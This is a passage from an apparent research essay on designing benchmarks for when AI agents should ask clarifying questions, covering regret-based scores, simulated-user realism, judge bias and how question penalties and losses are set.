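Agents may still use different amounts of the budget, so the benchmark should also compare them when they use the same amount of the principal's attention. Zhang and colleagues do this by mixing results. For example, if a new agent uses as much attention as 1.4 questions per session on average, they can compare it with an older agent capped at one question in 60% of sessions and two in the rest. This helps distinguish an agent that asks better questions from one that only asks less. The mixture matches average attention use but not the use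 in each session. A cap also reveals little about whether an agent knows when to stop asking, so some tasks should have no cap and instead deduct points for each question.

The benchmark can then replace ordinary recall with *loss-weighted recall*, the share of the expected loss that the agent's questions remove. Asking about the recipients and the old copy removes 26 of 30.55 units, or 85%, while asking about the time zone and the date format removes 15%. The weights must be expected losses under the best default. If the benchmark used the largest possible losses instead, an agent that asked only about the old copy would score 80%.

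Loss-weighted recall still gives 100% to an agent that asks every question, so it needs to be paired with a cap on questions or a penalty for each one. It also misleads when answers are useful only together, in which case the benchmark has to value sets of questions. Expected losses also depend on what information an agent already has, since an agent that can guess the right time zone has less reason to ask for it. The designers can reduce this problem by drawing the hidden answers at random, with known frequencies, and putting those frequencies in a file the agent can read.

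*Regret* is the value of the best set of questions of the same size minus the value of the agent's set. An agent that asks about the time zone and the date format has a regret of 26 − 4.55 = 21.45. The interrogator, which asks all four questions, has zero regret because there is only one possible set of four, so this score also needs a cap on questions or a penalty for each question.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, include a price. Their agent has to find out which of several meanings a user has in mind. It earns 1 point for the right meaning, minus a charge for the length of its messages and penalties for faults such as redundant questions. A planning program that works with the benchmark's list of meanings and useful questions provides a reference score. *Normalized regret* is:

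(reference score − agent's score) / (reference score − score for answering at once)

A normalized regret of 0 means the agent matched the reference, 1 means it did no better than answering immediately, and anything higher means its questions did more harm than good. With the best total of 10.55 as the reference, the interrogator in the database move has a normalized regret of 0.07. Asking nothing scores 1, and asking about the time zone and the date format scores 1.07.

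In the researchers' tests, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 found the right meaning about equally often, 79.5% and 79.3% of the time. But Scout took an average of 2.1 turns, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.1, and its normalized regret was 0.97, compared with 0.58. Measured by regret, Scout barely improved on answering at once, which would not be visible from success rates alone.

However, the length penalty can outweigh everything else in the score. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning 74.5% of the time, but its length penalty averaged 4.58 points in a task where success earns 1. The reference also depends on the list behind it, so the benchmark can penalize a useful question that is not on the list. The score treats every wrong meaning the same, and Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high. Combining their regret measure with losses that vary by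 gap would address this.

### Tasks that need no questions

The right number of questions should be zero on some tasks, so that an agent cannot do well by asking out of habit. *When and What to Ask* similarly measures how often a model keeps asking after it has everything it needs.

Agents can adjust how often they ask questions to some extent. When Pu and colleagues told an agent that the user was waiting to help, it asked 0.99 questions per run on tasks that always failed without the missing information. When the user was busy and the agent could reliably fill in the missing information itself, it asked 0.22 per run.

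A fully specified task may be too easy to recognize. A harder test would include real doubts that are not worth a question. If the date format were the only open decision in the database move, asking about it would have a penalty of 3 and a value of 2. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure would fail this test, while one that weighs the penalty against the value would pass.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one respect

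In both versions of the database move, the agent should ask about the recipients. Its other question should be about the time zone if nobody can correct the scheduled jobs, or about the old copy if staff can reset them. An agent that follows a fixed checklist will get one version wrong. The benchmark could give credit only for getting both right, as Liu and colleagues do in their tests of when to act and when to hold back.

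Nguyen-Hien and colleagues came close to this design when they tested REVOIR on the same ambiguous questions with and without user corrections.

Changing only one thing is difficult, though, as Pochampally's pairs showed. A model might also react to a word such as "permanently" rather than to the action's effects. The designers could instead put the difference in a file the agent has to read, such as a policy on how long the company keeps backups.

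### Credit for stating assumptions

An agent can sometimes avoid a question by reporting what it assumed. If it tells the principal which time zone it used, the chance that someone notices a mistake might rise from 90% to 100%. The expected loss from the time zone would then fall from 2.55 to 1.5. But reporting the recipient list after sending the email achieves almost nothing.

A fixed bonus for each stated assumption would reward an agent for listing fifty of them. A better benchmark would have the simulated principal read the agent's report and correct any mistakes it reveals that can still be repaired. It would then count only the remaining loss, plus a penalty for making the principal read the report. Real people may skim, so the simulated principal should sometimes miss a mistake.

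### Whether simulated users resemble people

Most of these tests need a language model to play the principal, and language models are imperfect substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The simulated users were more cooperative, revealed more information at the start and objected less to the agent's mistakes. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

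An agent has little reason to ask questions if a simulated user volunteers everything at the start. If the simulated user answers every question willingly and completely, asking looks more useful than it would be with a real person. The simulated users also rated the agents too kindly, so a benchmark should not rely on them to judge how burdensome the questions were.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

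Which agent scores higher can also depend on how helpful the user is. In Ta and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick scored almost the same with cooperative users, at 0.566 and 0.565. Llama 4 Maverick led by 0.529 to 0.433 with vague users, and by 0.490 to 0.400 with users who contradicted themselves. A benchmark should therefore include several kinds of user and report results for each separately.

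The usual checks on simulated users may miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults, such as approving broken work, revealing all the requirements too early and favouring one agent. They tried four existing sets of checks. Three caught five or six faults, and the fourth, adapted from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, caught none. All four missed favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking.

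The researchers' checks caught all ten faults, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the same team chose the faults and designed the checks. One check, which tests whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as a trusted reference, is especially relevant to a benchmark. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that imitated users best. Because realistic conversation doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking, the designers of a question benchmark should have real people work with every agent on a sample of the tasks and check that the ranking stays the same.

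### Whether judges can be trusted

A model that judges questions can also distort the scores. The judge in HiL-Bench had 97% precision and 91% recall against human labels, so it rejected about 9% of valid questions. If its errors are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of four blockers, without retrying, will get all four answers only 69% of the time. Each wrongly rejected question also lowers the agent's precision. Trinh and colleagues reduced the problem by adding accepted phrasings to tasks where the judge missed too many valid questions.

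Judges may also favour models from their own company. Zhang and colleagues used an OpenAI model to score readability. In 42 pairs comparing a message from an OpenAI model with one from another company's model, human annotators tended to find the OpenAI message more readable. The judge preferred it even more strongly, and all eight of its disagreements with the annotators favoured OpenAI.

This bias could make OpenAI's models seem less demanding of the user's attention, so the researchers repeated their comparisons using only the number of questions. The order of the two models stayed the same in 237 of 252 comparisons. Of the 15 that changed, 11 were between an OpenAI model and another company's model. Most of the rankings do not depend on the judge, but some close ones do. A benchmark should check any new judge against human ratings and report the plain question count beside the judged score.

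### Who sets the price and the losses

The principal should set the penalty for each question, because questions take up their time. The people who would have to deal with a mistake are best placed to estimate the loss it would cause. The agent's developer should set neither figure, since it could choose values that favor its own product. For the same reason, it is best to set both figures before running the agents. Zhang and colleagues chose their illustrative penalty for attention after the evaluation, but they also report reward and attention cost separately, so readers can apply their own penalty.

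Principals differ in how much they mind questions, so scoring agents at a range of penalties per question is more informative than using a single penalty. Of the four agents in the database move, the interrogator has the best total if the penalty is below about 2.3. The agent that asks about the recipients and the old copy is best between 2.3 and 13, and the silent agent is best above 13. The agent that asks about the time zone and the date format is never best.

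Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made this kind of comparison on their ambiguous questions, where a perfect answer scores 1. REVOIR led the other methods whenever the penalty for each clarification was above 0.008 points if answers were final, or 0.002 if users could correct them, so its lead does not depend on choosing one particular penalty. However, they used each method's best setting at every penalty, which favours methods with more settings.

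Losses need the same treatment. If the loss from a wrong date format were 7 instead of 4, the interrogator would outscore the agent that asks about the recipients and the old copy, and two reasonable people could easily disagree by that much. But the loss would have to rise to about 47 before the time zone and the date format became the better pair to ask about. The designers could collect estimates from several people who know the work, recalculate the scores across the range of their answers, and treat two agents as tied if their order keeps changing.
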